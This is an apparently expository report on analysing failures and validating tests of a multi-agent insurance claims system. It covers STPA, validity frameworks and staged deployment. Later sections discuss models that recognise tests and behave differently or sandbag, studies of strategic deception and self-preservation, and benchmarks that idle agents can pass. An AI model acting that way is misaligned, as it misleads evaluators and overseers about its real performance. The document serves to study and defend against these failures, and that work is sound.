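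Records of one system's failures may also be of little help in predicting another's. *Efficient Failure Management for Multi-Agent Systems with Reasoning Trace Representation* (2026) classified the failures of three open-source systems by type. In a coding system, 48% of failures involved incorrect code and 34% a bad division of the task. In a system that diagnoses faults in computer services, 53% involved missing a critical trace and 42% a faulty query for measurements, and neither type appeared in the other two systems.

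In *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026) compared a broader set of records with Cemri and colleagues' list of failure types. They drew up their own types from 397 failures described in research papers, then used them to classify 1,196 failures reported on GitHub. They set aside any failure that did not fit. When several of these shared a mechanism, they added a new type and rechecked the failures they had already coded. They ended up with 65 types, and 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no counterpart in Cemri and colleagues' list.

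Part of that 63% comes from a difference in scope. Li and colleagues included single agents, tools and outside services, whereas Cemri and colleagues made finer distinctions about coordination. The figure also depends on how one matches the types. In a separate inspection of 50 GitHub failures, 39 did not fit the older list, against 33 in the type-by-type comparison, and the two methods agreed on only 36 of the 50. These failures are still relevant to the insurer because its agents use tools and outside services.

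The papers emphasised planning and reasoning, while the GitHub reports more often concerned tools and the execution of actions. Li and colleagues point out that this difference may reflect what each source reports rather than how often each kind of failure occurs. Companies also bias the record by not disclosing failures they find internally. Reid and colleagues note that public incident databases lack these subtler failures and mostly contain harms that have already become public.

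### Starting from unacceptable losses

Safety engineers often have to analyse systems that have not failed yet. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they go through a system's components, ask how each could fail, and trace the effects. For the payment agent, they might list sending the wrong amount, using the wrong account and paying twice. The method is orderly and fairly easy, but it can miss accidents in which every component does its job.

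Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was designed with such accidents in mind. It grew out of the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's work on accidents, and engineers now use it in aviation, rail and the car industry, among others. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, describes four stages, which look like this for the claims system:

1. The analyst lists the losses that the organisation and others cannot accept, such as paying a fraudulent claim or leaving a valid claimant without money. Next come the hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss in bad conditions. One hazard is that a payment leaves while a fraud check is still open. Reversing it gives a safety constraint: no payment may leave while a fraud check is open.
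2. The analyst draws the control structure, which means who can direct whom and what information comes back. Suppose that the fraud agent can put a hold on a payment, and that the payment service reports when the money has gone.
3. For each control action, such as placing a hold, the analyst asks how it could be unsafe. There are four possibilities to consider, whether or not a safeguard already exists.
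4. The analyst works out how each unsafe action could come about. Perhaps the fraud agent receives a document late, or misunderstands how long a hold lasts.

The third stage does most of the work. For the hold, it might produce the following:

| How the action could be unsafe | Example |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it | The fraud agent places no hold on a claim with a forged invoice |
| Taking it causes harm | The fraud agent holds a valid payment that a family needs for emergency housing |
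| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The hold arrives after the money has gone |
| It lasts too long or ends too soon | The hold expires before the fraud agent has finished checking |

The last row shows the difference between the two methods. Suppose the payment service automatically lifts every hold after 48 hours, but in a busy week the fraud agent needs three days to check a claim. The service follows its rules, the fraud agent checks carefully, and the payment agent pays a claim that has no hold on it. An engineer using FMEA could find this problem, but only by treating the normal expiry of a hold as a failure.

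*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the first stage to AI agents. The analyst lists everyone the system affects, including people who never use it, writes down what each of them values, and turns each value into a loss. In the paper's example, a user enters a medical appointment into a calendar. An agent moves a meeting to make room for it and reveals the nature of the appointment in an email to colleagues. The user values privacy and the colleagues value prompt notice of the change, so the agent has to satisfy both requirements. An insurer's list would include the other driver and the witnesses, whose details are in the claim file although they never dealt with the agents.

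STPA takes time, but an organisation can start with the most serious losses. Mylius cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers spent five months part-time on the analysis. They found defects, and finding them up front could probably have helped Google prevent at least four major incidents.

The method does not estimate how likely a failure is. It also depends on the drawing from the second stage, so an analysis of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests would have missed the agents' message board unless somebody had drawn the shared software store as a route between agents. The method has difficulty with gradual changes too, because agents can drift towards a false belief without anyone giving a command.

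### Using language models to do the analysis

Checking every control action in four ways is tedious, so it is tempting to give the work to a language model. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a tool that does this. The model first lists the losses, hazards and controllers. The software then creates an empty slot for every combination of controller, control action and unsafe possibility. The model must fill each slot or explain why it does not apply, so it cannot skip one just because it seems unimportant.

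The third stage is therefore complete only relative to the first two. If the model omits a controller at the start, the software creates no slots for it. A full table can also contain poor answers. Tetteh and colleagues describe typical errors of such tools, including citing nonexistent safety standards and writing constraints too vague to test, such as "the system should be safe".

They also had the tool analyse its own design, to see whether it would arrive at the 29 principles they had set for it. Two stronger models together recovered 26 of the 29, while a weaker pair recovered 15, so the results depended heavily on the choice of model. But the principles were identified by matching keyword patterns, and an AI judge agreed with those matches with a kappa of only 0.39. The test also does not measure how many real hazards a model would miss in an insurer's system.

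A sensible approach would be for people to decide the losses and the control structure, a model to fill in the table, and people to review the entries connected to the worst losses. The tool's analyses contained between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system, so reviewing them all with equal care may not be realistic.

### What each approach finds in the claims system

A patient analyst could find almost any failure from any of the three starting points, but each starting point makes some failures much easier to notice than others.

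The list of known failure types leads directly to the case where the assessment agent and the fraud agent both accept forged invoices because they run on the same model. The insurer's records would probably not show this failure, since a claim that every agent approved looks like a success. An analyst using STPA would ask what happens if the fraud agent fails to place a hold, but might count the assessment agent as a second, independent check and so miss the failure.

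Records are better at revealing dull technical problems. Suppose a supplier updates the document reader, which then splits two-page invoices into separate documents, and the intake agent enters one repair as two. None of the six modes of 2025 would lead an analyst to consider a supplier's update, and an STPA analyst would have to imagine this fault in the fourth stage. But developers often report faults in tools and outside services, so someone reading bug reports would soon think to check the document reader.

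STPA reveals failures like the 48-hour hold. No agent passes on an error or gives in to another's opinion, so the list of known failure types is little help in finding it. The records contain no sign of it until the first busy week, and by then the money may be gone.

For a small system, the insurer could start with the known types of failure, read a sample of its own logs and bug reports for the tools it uses, and reserve STPA for actions that are hard to reverse, such as payments. STPA is probably unnecessary for putting a claim into the right folder.

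### How to tell that the list is incomplete

Nobody can prove that a list of failure modes is complete. Reid and colleagues observe that conventional risk assessment relies on a full account of what a system will do, which is impossible to give for agents with a broad remit. But there are several ways to discover that the list is missing something.

The most direct sign that a list of failures is incomplete is a failure that does not fit it. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a case in which agents looking for consensus anchored on a midpoint, and no single entry in the list of Cemri and colleagues quite covered it. An analyst limited to a fixed list will tend to put such a case in the nearest category, so it is better to include an "unclassified" option and read those cases regularly. When a claim shows that a person overruled the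 agents, the insurer should also check whether the reason is on the list.

Many logs in a row without a new type of failure are evidence only against common failures. If a failure occurs independently in a share *p* of runs, the chance that it never appears in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. In 150 runs, a failure that affects 2% of runs has about a 5% chance of never appearing, and one that affects a run in a thousand has an 86% chance. Collecting more of the same logs would reveal rare failures only slowly, and would not reveal failures that need conditions those logs never contain, such as a flood that brings in thousands of claims at once. Adding a different source, as Li and colleagues did with GitHub, may be more useful than adding more traces from the same source.

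Two analysts can also work independently and compare their lists to estimate how many failure modes they both missed. Ecologists use the same method to count fish in a lake. Suppose one analyst finds 20 failure modes, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second analyst found half of the first analyst's 20. If the second analyst also found half of all the failure modes, there are about 30 in total. The two lists contain 25 different ones, so both analysts missed about five. This estimate is probably too low, because people overlook the same obscure things.

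Two language models may share even more blind spots than two people do. Their lists are also hard to compare. When Tetteh and colleagues first compared analyses by matching labels exactly, the tool reported total disagreement because the models had given different names to the same controllers. Matching by shared words worked better, but the match rate was still 43 to 61 percentage points lower than with matching by meaning.

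Finally, the analyst can check the list against the system's inventory. Every link, tool and person inside the boundary should have at least one failure mode or a written reason for having none, and every unacceptable loss should have at least one route leading to it. In the claims system, this check would quickly reveal if the analysis covered four agents in detail but omitted the person who approves large payments.

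## Whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it

With a list of possible failures, the insurer can start testing for them. Suppose it takes 200 old claims that contain forged repair invoices and runs them through all four agents in a sandbox. The system holds back 190 of them. The insurer's managers might draw any of these conclusions:

- The system stopped 95% of these forgeries.
- The system will stop about 95% of next year's forgeries.
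- The system is good at detecting fraud.
- The system can safely pay claims of up to $10,000 without a person's approval.

Only the statement about these 200 forgeries follows directly from the result. The forecast for next year assumes that forgers will keep using the same methods. "Fraud" includes staged accidents, where every invoice may be genuine. Whether to raise the payment limit from $5,000 to $10,000 also depends on how many honest claims the system would hold up, and the test contained none.

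Validity is the degree to which evidence supports the conclusion someone draws from a test for a particular use. A test can therefore be valid for one conclusion but not for another.

### Where the idea comes from

The idea comes from educational and psychological testing. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gives the example of an employer who tests how well workers manipulate blocks. The employer cares about the scores only because they may predict how well people do the job, which the employer can check later.

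A test of anxiety is harder to validate because no single outcome settles how anxious someone is. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. The correlation shows that the test predicts sweating, but the test might be measuring academic ambition, since ambitious students would probably sweat too. The case for anxiety is stronger if the scores also match friends' ratings of tenseness and have little to do with the students' career aims. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) quotes Cronbach and Meehl's statement that "One does not validate a test, but only a principle for making inferences."

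Psychologists use the term "construct" for an attribute that can't be measured directly, such as anxiety. Samuel Messick broadened construct validity to include how people use test scores. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) lists six aspects of Messick's version, including whether scores generalise to other populations and settings, and what risks of bias come with using them.

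Salaudeen and colleagues adapted this tradition to AI, and Reid and colleagues based their 2025 report's treatment of validity on that work. Unlike Messick, Salaudeen and colleagues do not put every kind of validity under construct validity. A test can help predict an outcome even if people disagree about what the test measures.

Salaudeen and colleagues advise starting with the claim. A model's success on International Mathematical Olympiad problems is reasonable evidence that it can solve textbook linear algebra problems, but much weaker evidence that it reasons about mathematics as well as a human expert. The further the claim goes beyond what the test measured, the more evidence it needs. They distinguish five kinds of validity, each with its own question.

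| Kind | Question | In the test of forged invoices |
|---|---|---|
| Content | "Does your evaluation cover all relevant cases?" | Do the 200 claims include the kinds of forgery that the insurer receives? |
| Criterion | "Does your evaluation correlate with a known validated standard?" | Do the system's holds match the findings of fraud investigators? |
| Construct | "Does your evaluation truly measure the intended construct?" | Do the agents detect forgery, or something else that the 200 claims have in common? |
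| External | "Does your evaluation generalize across different environments or settings?" | Will the agents do as well on live claims? |
| Consequential | "Does your evaluation consider the real-world impact of test interpretation and use?" | What happens to claimants if the insurer acts on the 95%? |

### Consistent results can still mislead

If the insurer repeats the test and the system stops 189 forgeries, then 191, the result is reliable, but that does not make the conclusion valid. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) describe reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same thing by methods that are as similar as possible, and validity as agreement when the methods are as different as possible.

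Suppose that all 200 forgeries came from one gang, which misspelt the same street name on every invoice. The agents might stop about 190 of them each time they were tested, just by noticing the misspelling. Adding more of the gang's forgeries would not reveal this problem, because they would all contain the same misspelling. It would only narrow the 95% confidence interval for the stopping rate on similar forgeries, from about 91–97% with 190 stopped out of 200 to about 94–96% with 1,900 out of 2,000. A different method, such as asking fraud investigators to make new forgeries, could reveal the problem.

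Inconsistent results can come from the agents, which can behave differently each time they run, or from the scoring. If the system stops a particular forgery in only half of the runs, the test may have correctly found that the system is erratic. If two scorings of the same log disagree, the scoring is at fault. The insurer should therefore rescore a few logs before attributing the inconsistency to the agents.

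### Content: which cases the test includes

According to Cronbach and Meehl, a tester establishes content validity by defining the full set of relevant cases and then sampling from it systematically. The insurer's list of failure modes supplies much of that set.

Suppose the insurer wants to know how well its agents coordinate when information is missing. A simulation would have good content validity if it varied which agent has the photographs, how long messages take to arrive and how soon a payment is due. Reid and colleagues suggest a similar mix of conditions. The forged-invoice test would lack content validity if all 200 invoices were for car repairs but the insurer also applied the result to damaged homes.

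The proportion of each kind of case in the test also matters. Suppose the system misses 2% of forged car invoices and 20% of forged home invoices. If 90% of the forgeries in the test are car invoices, the system will miss 3.8% of all forgeries in the test. If only 70% of the forgeries that arrive in use are car invoices, it will miss 7.4% of all forgeries, almost twice the rate in the test, even though the agents perform just as well on each kind of invoice.

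To check for this, the insurer can draw a grid with its failure modes down the side and types of claim along the top, then write the number of test cases in each cell. If a cell is empty, the insurer needs to either add cases or narrow the conclusion. Someone who did not design the test should look for missing rows, since the designer has already included every failure mode they thought of.

### Criterion: whether the score predicts an outcome

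*Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) is mainly about tests of abstract capabilities, but it argues that evaluators should think first about prediction. This fits risk analysis well, because the insurer often measures something early, hoping to predict what it will only find out later.

For example, a test might count the fields that the intake agent leaves blank. If staff later correct 30 of every 100 claims with blank fields, but only 3 of every 100 without them, the count has criterion validity as a predictor of corrections. A progress score that gives a point for each completed stage would probably lack this validity. The agents complete all four stages even when they pay the wrong amount, so a claim paid incorrectly would score as highly as one paid correctly.

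A score recorded before the outcome is known can later be compared with that outcome, but the outcome may be a poor standard. Cronbach and Meehl describe a psychiatrist who rated a patient as rigid partly because the patient had straightened a desk blotter. An insurer has a similar problem if its investigators only look at claims that the fraud agent has flagged. Any forgery the agent misses will stay in the records as an honest claim, making the agent look more accurate than it is. To estimate how many it misses, the investigators also need to examine a random sample of the claims that the system paid.

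### Construct: the trouble with counting agreement

Reid and colleagues ask how a count of messages expressing agreement could fail to measure coordination. The count is tempting to use because it is easy to produce and two people would get nearly the same result.

If the intake agent reads $1,200 as $12,000 and the other three agents reply that they agree, the count is high and the insurer overpays. An agent that objected to the amount would lower the count but improve the result. Agents that pass their work along in a well-designed form may coordinate well without telling each other that they agree.

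The count could still be a rough guide if agreement usually accompanies coordination, which the insurer can test. It first has to define coordination, for example as agents resolving contradictions before payment and not duplicating each other's work. Then it can check whether claims with more agreement have fewer unresolved contradictions, and whether the count mostly depends on something irrelevant, such as how many messages the agents send. It can also disrupt coordination by withholding the photographs from the assessment agent. If the results get worse but the count stays the same, the count is not measuring coordination.

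A better measure would use planted contradictions. The insurer could take 100 claims, date each repair invoice before the accident, and count how often the agents resolve the conflict before payment. This would be good evidence of how they handle contradictory dates, but the insurer would need to test other kinds of conflict to draw a conclusion about coordination in general.

Scores from the same method can also look more meaningful than they are. Campbell and Fiske reanalysed data from 1934 in which schoolchildren rated each other's character. Ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with ratings of honesty, but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The method seems to have affected the scores more than the trait did. An AI judge that scores one transcript for coordination, accuracy and politeness could produce the same pattern, so the insurer should compare at least one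 of those scores with something outside the transcript, such as payment records.

It is often easier to avoid the construct. If the claim is about the share of forged invoices that the system pays, the insurer can measure that share directly. Salaudeen and colleagues regard construct validity as trivially satisfied in such cases. Content and external validity still need checking.

### Tests that an idle agent can pass

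These problems are common in published tests. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, audited ten popular benchmarks for agents. They checked whether an agent needs the intended ability to succeed at a task, and whether the scoring correctly recognises success. Seven had flaws in their tasks, seven in their scoring, and all ten had limitations in how they reported results.

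An agent can pass a benchmark's tasks without being able to do them. In some airline tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for customer service agents, the customer asks for something impossible, such as changing a ticket that does not allow changes, and the agent is supposed to recognise this and refuse. But the scoring also accepted an empty response, so an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent running on GPT-4o. Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could score 100% on SWE-Lancer, a software benchmark, without resolving any of its tasks.

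The study covered well-known benchmarks with public code, so its figure of seven in ten is not an estimate for tests in general. Developers have since repaired some of these benchmarks. Still, they were used by leading AI companies or had won academic awards, so an insurer's own test has probably had less scrutiny.

An idle agent is worth running on any new test. In the forged-invoice test, a payment agent that never pays anyone would stop all 200 forgeries and outscore the real system, so the test also needs genuine invoices that the agent should pay.

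### External: whether the result carries over to live use

Testing in a sandbox with the real document reader and a copy of last month's claims, including blurred photographs, gives the insurer some reason to expect similar results in live use. If a small pilot then produces a similar error rate, the case for external validity is fairly good, at least under the pilot's conditions.

Reid and colleagues give an example with a much wider gap between the test and the conclusion. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, although both would do better by cooperating. An agent that betrays the other player will not necessarily be greedy when it negotiates over a real company's budget, where it has more options and will meet the same agents again.

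The practical check is to change one condition at a time, such as the number of claims waiting or the length of the run, and see whether the result changes. An identical test does not guarantee a fair comparison. According to *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), applying the same procedure is neither necessary nor sufficient for valid measurement. For example, if one supplier trained its fraud agent on the insurer's 200 old claims and another did not, testing both agents on those claims would favour the first supplier.

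External validity is also the main weakness in the evidence on a much larger risk, loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) applies the framework of Salaudeen and colleagues to 19 studies of properties such as strategic deception and self-preservation. Three raters judged the construct, content and external validity of each study, and settled disagreements by majority vote. They rated none of the studies high on external validity, because the experiments typically took place in artificial settings.

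Uuk and colleagues conclude that the evidence makes loss of control "weakly plausible". They mean that the evidence is weak, which doesn't show that loss of control is unlikely. They suspect that high external validity may be impossible to achieve responsibly in tests of the most dangerous behaviours, since nobody should let an agent copy itself across the internet to find out whether it can.

The ratings depend a good deal on judgement, and the sample leans towards influential studies. The models date from mid-2025 or earlier, so the findings are better evidence of weaknesses in testing than of what current models can do.

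### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from real use may behave differently in each. It might take more care if its answer appears likely to be graded, or less if no real money appears to be involved. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

Suppose the model recognises a share *r* of the test cases. It fails at a rate *f*ₜ on those and at a rate *f*ᵤ on the rest. The failure rate in the test is then:

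*f* = *r* × *f*ₜ + (1 − *r*) × *f*ᵤ

If the model recognises 60% of the cases as tests and never fails on them, an overall failure rate of 2% means that it fails on 5% of the others. The insurer should expect a failure rate closer to 5% in live use, where there is no test to recognise. Repeating the test would keep giving 2%, so this is another case where a reliable result can mislead.

The insurer does not know *r*, but it can check whether the agents behave differently when they recognise a test. It could prepare two versions of each claim, one with obvious signs of a test, such as round amounts and a claimant called "Test User", and one that looks ordinary. The insurer has a problem if the agents treat the two versions differently, but identical treatment is only mildly reassuring, because the agents may have recognised both as tests. A better check is to put realistic test claims into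 the live queue and block their payments at the last step, outside the agents' view.

Uuk and colleagues ask, when assessing a study's external validity, whether there are reasons to expect that awareness of the test affected the results, and whether the study checked for this. They rated situational awareness, which includes a model's ability to work out its circumstances, as "weakly implausible", but more generous scoring could have changed this to "weakly plausible". That rating does not justify assuming that a model in use at the end of 2026 cannot recognise a test.

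### Consequential: what happens if someone acts on the score

An accurate score can still lead to a bad decision. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 claims contain a forged invoice. The system holds 95 of them, but it also holds 4% of the 9,900 honest claims, or 396. About four in five of the held claims would be honest. This may be acceptable if a person reviews every hold within a day, but it is much harder to defend if a family has to wait three weeks for emergency housing.

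The insurer would handle this well if it decided in advance that a good result would lead only to a three-month pilot, with a cap on total payments and a quick way to challenge a hold. A wrong conclusion would then do limited harm. Reid and colleagues describe the opposite case, where a benchmark misses a critical failure mode and the organisation uses the result to justify deployment. Scores can also create bad incentives. If managers reward staff for reaching 95%, staff may tune the agents' prompts to the 200 test invoices.

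Test designers can check whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it by writing down beforehand which decision each possible result would lead to and who would lose out if that decision were wrong. Claims staff and people who represent claimants may know of consequences that the designers have missed.

Some measurement theorists would not call a test's support for a conclusion "validity". As Salaudeen and colleagues explain, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued in 2004 that a test is valid if it measures the attribute it is supposed to measure, however people use the scores. This definition is tidier because an accurate test remains valid when somebody misuses it. Salaudeen and colleagues prefer the broader definition because AI tests inform decisions with serious consequences. The choice matters little to the insurer as long as somebody examines the decision.

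### Weaknesses at several stages

A test can lose validity in its tasks, in its simulated environment and in its scoring. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, models how these losses combine:

*V*ₜₒₜₐₗ ≤ *V*₁ × *V*₂ × *V*₃

Here *V*₁ measures how well the tasks represent what the tester wants to measure, *V*₂ how closely the simulation matches real use, and *V*₃ how well the scoring agrees with an independent standard. Each lies between 0 and 1. In Caban's example, a test loses 30% of its validity in the tasks, 20% in the simulation and 25% in the scoring:

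0.70 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.42

At most 42% of the validity remains, although no stage lost more than 30%. The losses compound across stages, just as errors compound across the four agents that are each right 95% of the time.

Caban calls this a heuristic, not a theorem. It assumes that the losses are independent, and it treats different kinds of quantities as signal-to-noise ratios. As Caban defines them, *V*₁ compares two distributions of tasks, while *V*₂ and *V*₃ measure agreement, so it is not obvious what their product measures.

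The 42% figure depends on the assumption of independence and is not a true upper limit. If each value is the share of test cases that a stage handles properly, the total could be anywhere from 25% to 70%, depending on how much the faults overlap. Caban also warns that if one company's models generate the tasks, play the customers and score the results, they may share biases that inflate all three values, and the estimates may not reveal this.

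The numbers are also hard to obtain. Caban examined five benchmark configurations and could not calculate the total for any of them, mainly because most used a single fixed scoring rule. Such a rule gives the same answer the same score every time, even when the score is wrong. For example, a rule that checks for the word "Paris" would accept the answer "Paris is not the capital; Madrid is".

Even published estimates of *V*₁ need checking. Caban sets it at 0.59 for SWE-bench, a test of fixing software bugs, and gives as the reason that better test cases changed 41% of the leaderboard for the benchmark's Verified version. Zhu and colleagues put that change at 24%, which would make *V*₁ 0.76.

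Caban suggests that organisations should not base consequential decisions on a test with a total of 0.50 or less unless they validate it independently. Given these uncertainties, the cut-off is only a rule of thumb. The formula is more useful for deciding what to improve first. In the example, raising the simulation from 0.80 to 0.95 or the scoring from 0.75 to 0.90 would bring the total to about 0.50, and raising the tasks from 0.70 to 0.85 would bring it to 0.51. The differences are small, so the insurer might as well start with whichever stage is cheapest to fix.

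### A one-page validity record

This method may seem too abstract to a manager who must soon decide whether to raise the payment limit, and Salaudeen and colleagues say that no single checklist can resolve every question of validity. Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI* (2025), a guide for policymakers by four members of the same team, reduces the method to asking what someone is claiming, what they tested, and whether the two match.

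The insurer can write its answers on one page:

- Decision: whether the system may pay claims of up to $10,000 without a person's approval.
- Claim: over the next three months, the system will miss no more than one in ten forged repair invoices on claims of up to $10,000.
- Evidence: the system stopped 190 of 200 forgeries in a sandbox.

| Assumption | Check | What would overturn the claim |
|---|---|---|
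| The 200 forgeries resemble the ones that will arrive (content) | Sort them by type and amount, and compare them with recent investigations | The system misses many forgeries of a common type |
| The records identify forgeries correctly (criterion) | Investigate a random sample of paid claims | The sample suggests that the system misses more than one in ten |
| The agents detect forgery and not an accidental feature of the test (construct) | Have investigators make new forgeries without the old ones' shared features | The system stops far fewer of the new forgeries |
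| The agents behave the same way in live use (external) | Put realistic test claims in the live queue and block their payments | The system misses more than one in ten of them |

The consequential question is more about the decision than the claim, so it needs its own line: "Do not raise the limit if the system holds more honest claims than staff can review in a day." The insurer does not yet know how many that is, so it can tell the manager on Thursday that the limit should stay at $5,000 until someone has tested honest claims.

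Researchers already use similar records. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) goes through the checklist of Zhu and colleagues and reports how its test meets each part. For instance, a separate agent scores the results on data that the tested agent cannot access. The main gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a fuller reporting format based on 730 recommendations from 52 studies, but its review left out agent testing. A small organisation will probably find a one-page record easier to keep up to date.

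A record also helps when people accept a conclusion for different reasons. Suppose the insurer reports that large losses from forged invoices are unlikely, and cites the 190 forgeries that the system stopped. An outside reviewer might agree, but mainly because a person checks every payment above $5,000. The reviewer has not endorsed the fraud agent. If the insurer later raises the limit to $10,000, the reviewer's reason no longer applies to payments between $5,000 and $10,000, and the insurer should not cite the review to support the change.

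## Testing in stages, from simulation to monitored use

A sandbox test is safe for claimants but may not match live use, and a more realistic live test can send money to the wrong person. In their 2025 report, Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages that gradually increase the harm a failure could do. The insurer should then find many failures before they can do much harm.

### The four stages

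In simulation and probing, the agents work on simplified problems. The insurer might tell the assessment agent and the fraud agent different things about the same accident and see whether either points out the contradiction. Mistakes do almost no harm at this stage, so it is the best time to try unlikely situations and compare designs. But people may read too much into the results. A simplified problem leaves out blurred photographs and unreliable tools, and a short run may end before the agents have adapted to each other. The insurer mostly gets early clues about what could fail, and occasionally a reason to abandon a design.

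In sandboxed testing, the whole system processes realistic claims in the configuration it will have in live use. This stage gives the first failure rates worth recording. But Reid and colleagues warn that a complex simulation can become more like real systems in general yet harder to match to any particular one. The sandbox may also have an unknown connection to the outside world.

A pilot uses a limited number of real cases, with extra safeguards and closer supervision. The insurer might process 400 car claims from one region while a person checks every payment. *For AI Developers*, a guide from Singapore's Government Technology Agency (GovTech), describes a similar plan for a fact-checking system with six agents. The team worried that the agents would accept unreliable sources on technical topics, so it planned small pilots in particular subjects, where experts could check the answers.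 A pilot shows how the agents cope with real cases and how people respond to them. Its results can be misleading if the cases are unusually easy, or if the supervisors fix problems that nobody will fix after the pilot ends.

Full deployment is still partly a test, because it includes cases and combinations of events that the pilot never covered. Reid and colleagues say that the organisation should monitor known failure modes and also have ways to discover new ones, such as user feedback. People may stop looking for new failures because the system has approval and seems to work.

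Reid and colleagues do not set numerical conditions for moving between stages. The insurer might choose these:

| Stage | Evidence | Move on when | Go back when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation and probing | Which failures are possible and what triggers them | Every serious failure found has a fix or a safeguard | A fix creates a new failure, so the design needs to change |
| Sandbox | Failure rates on realistic claims | The rate of each serious failure is below its limit, allowing for chance | A failure appears that the simulations never produced |
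| Pilot | Failure rates on real claims, and how staff and claimants respond | The results match the sandbox, even without the supervisors' corrections | Failures are much more common than expected, or a payment has no explanation |
| Full deployment | Trends and rare failures | There is no later stage, but a new type of claim needs its own pilot | An alarm sounds, a serious incident occurs, or somebody changes the system |

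The type of fault determines how far back the insurer has to go. If the document reader splits invoices in the pilot, the insurer can return to the sandbox, repair the fault and rerun the affected claims. The insurer probably needs new simulations if the assessment agent and the fraud agent each rely on the other to check borderline claims, because that is a fault in the design.

Researchers, AI companies and government institutes who met in Singapore in May 2026 arrived at a broader sequence for managing the risks of agents: design and development, testing and deployment, then operation and monitoring. Simulation, sandbox and pilot mostly fall within testing and deployment, so the four stages give more detail on how exposure should grow. The group's principle of "validated deployment" gives more detail on how to decide whether to release, update or withdraw an agent. It calls for criteria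 for each of these decisions, which should be stricter when the agent has more autonomy, more capabilities or a more sensitive job. It also calls for outside evaluators to check independently that the agent meets the criteria.

The two approaches work well together. The insurer could use the four stages and write down, before each one, what would make it withdraw the system. It should also take the earlier design stage seriously. If the intake agent doesn't need to edit the payment amount, removing that permission at the start is better than testing whether the agent misuses it.

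### When two stages disagree

If a new stage contradicts the earlier evidence, Reid and colleagues advise investigating before going any further. This makes sense even when the new result is still within the insurer's limits, because the earlier tests also supplied evidence about failures too rare to show up in a pilot. If the sandbox results were wrong about something common, the insurer has less reason to trust them about rare failures.

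Suppose the agents make 2 wrong payments in 400 simulated claims and 12 in a pilot of 400. A good first step is to run each of the 12 failed claims through the sandbox several times, since agents can succeed on a second attempt by luck. If the agents still fail, the earlier test claims were probably too easy. If they succeed, the cause may be in the live environment, such as a slower document reader, or in a prompt that somebody edited between the stages.

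The insurer should also check how wrong payments were counted at each stage. Perhaps people examined every pilot claim, while a simple program scored the sandbox and missed half of the wrong payments. In that case, the agents' performance fell less between the sandbox and the pilot than the figures suggest, because the sandbox errors were undercounted.

A pilot that goes much better than expected also needs an explanation. The supervisors may be correcting claims without recording the corrections, or wrong payments may go undetected for months.

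Small differences will often arise by chance. If the insurer compares 13 independent failure modes and investigates every difference that would arise by chance no more than 5% of the time, it has about a 49% chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.95¹³). It therefore helps to write down beforehand the result expected at each stage and how large a difference would stop the work. A single very serious failure should stop the work regardless of that limit.

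### What 300 clean runs show

Suppose the claims system completes 300 independent runs without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of such a clean result would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The insurer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. A handy approximation for any number of clean runs *n* is:

upper bound ≈ 3/*n*

A failure rate of 1% would mean 100 failures in 10,000 claims, so "we saw no failures" is much weaker evidence than it sounds. The insurer would need about 1,500 runs without a failure to lower the bound to 2 in 1,000, and about 30,000 to lower it to 1 in 10,000. A single failure in the 300 runs would raise the bound to about 1.6%.

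The 1% bound assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the insurer got its 300 runs by processing 30 claims ten times each. Reid and colleagues recommend such repeats because agents vary from run to run, but repeats add little information about other claims. If the agents always treated a given claim the same way, the insurer would have only 30 independent observations and an upper bound of about 10%. With some variation between runs, the bound would fall between 1% and 10%.

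The insurer also needs to decide when it has tested enough. *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation* (2026) describes a stopping rule for tests of automatic landing software. The tester counts each simulated landing as safe or unsafe and uses the results so far to calculate a probability in favour of approval. The tester approves the software if this probability is above an upper threshold, rejects it if the probability is below a lower one, and otherwise continues testing.

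The insurer might, for example, set a limit of 1% on the failure rate and assume at the start that every rate is equally plausible. After 300 runs without a failure, the probability that the true rate is below the limit is about 95%. With one failure in 300 runs it is about 80%, and with six it is about 3%. If the insurer approves at 95% and rejects at 5%, it would approve the system in the first case, keep testing in the second and reject it in the third. It should also decide in advance how often to check the results, because checking after every run and stopping at the first good result gives a bad system many chances to pass.

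The same reasoning can determine how quickly a pilot grows. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) proposes keeping a new system's early risk acceptably low and using its safe operation to justify a larger scale. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) explains that the method calculates a cautious lower bound on the chance of operating without failure for a limited future period.

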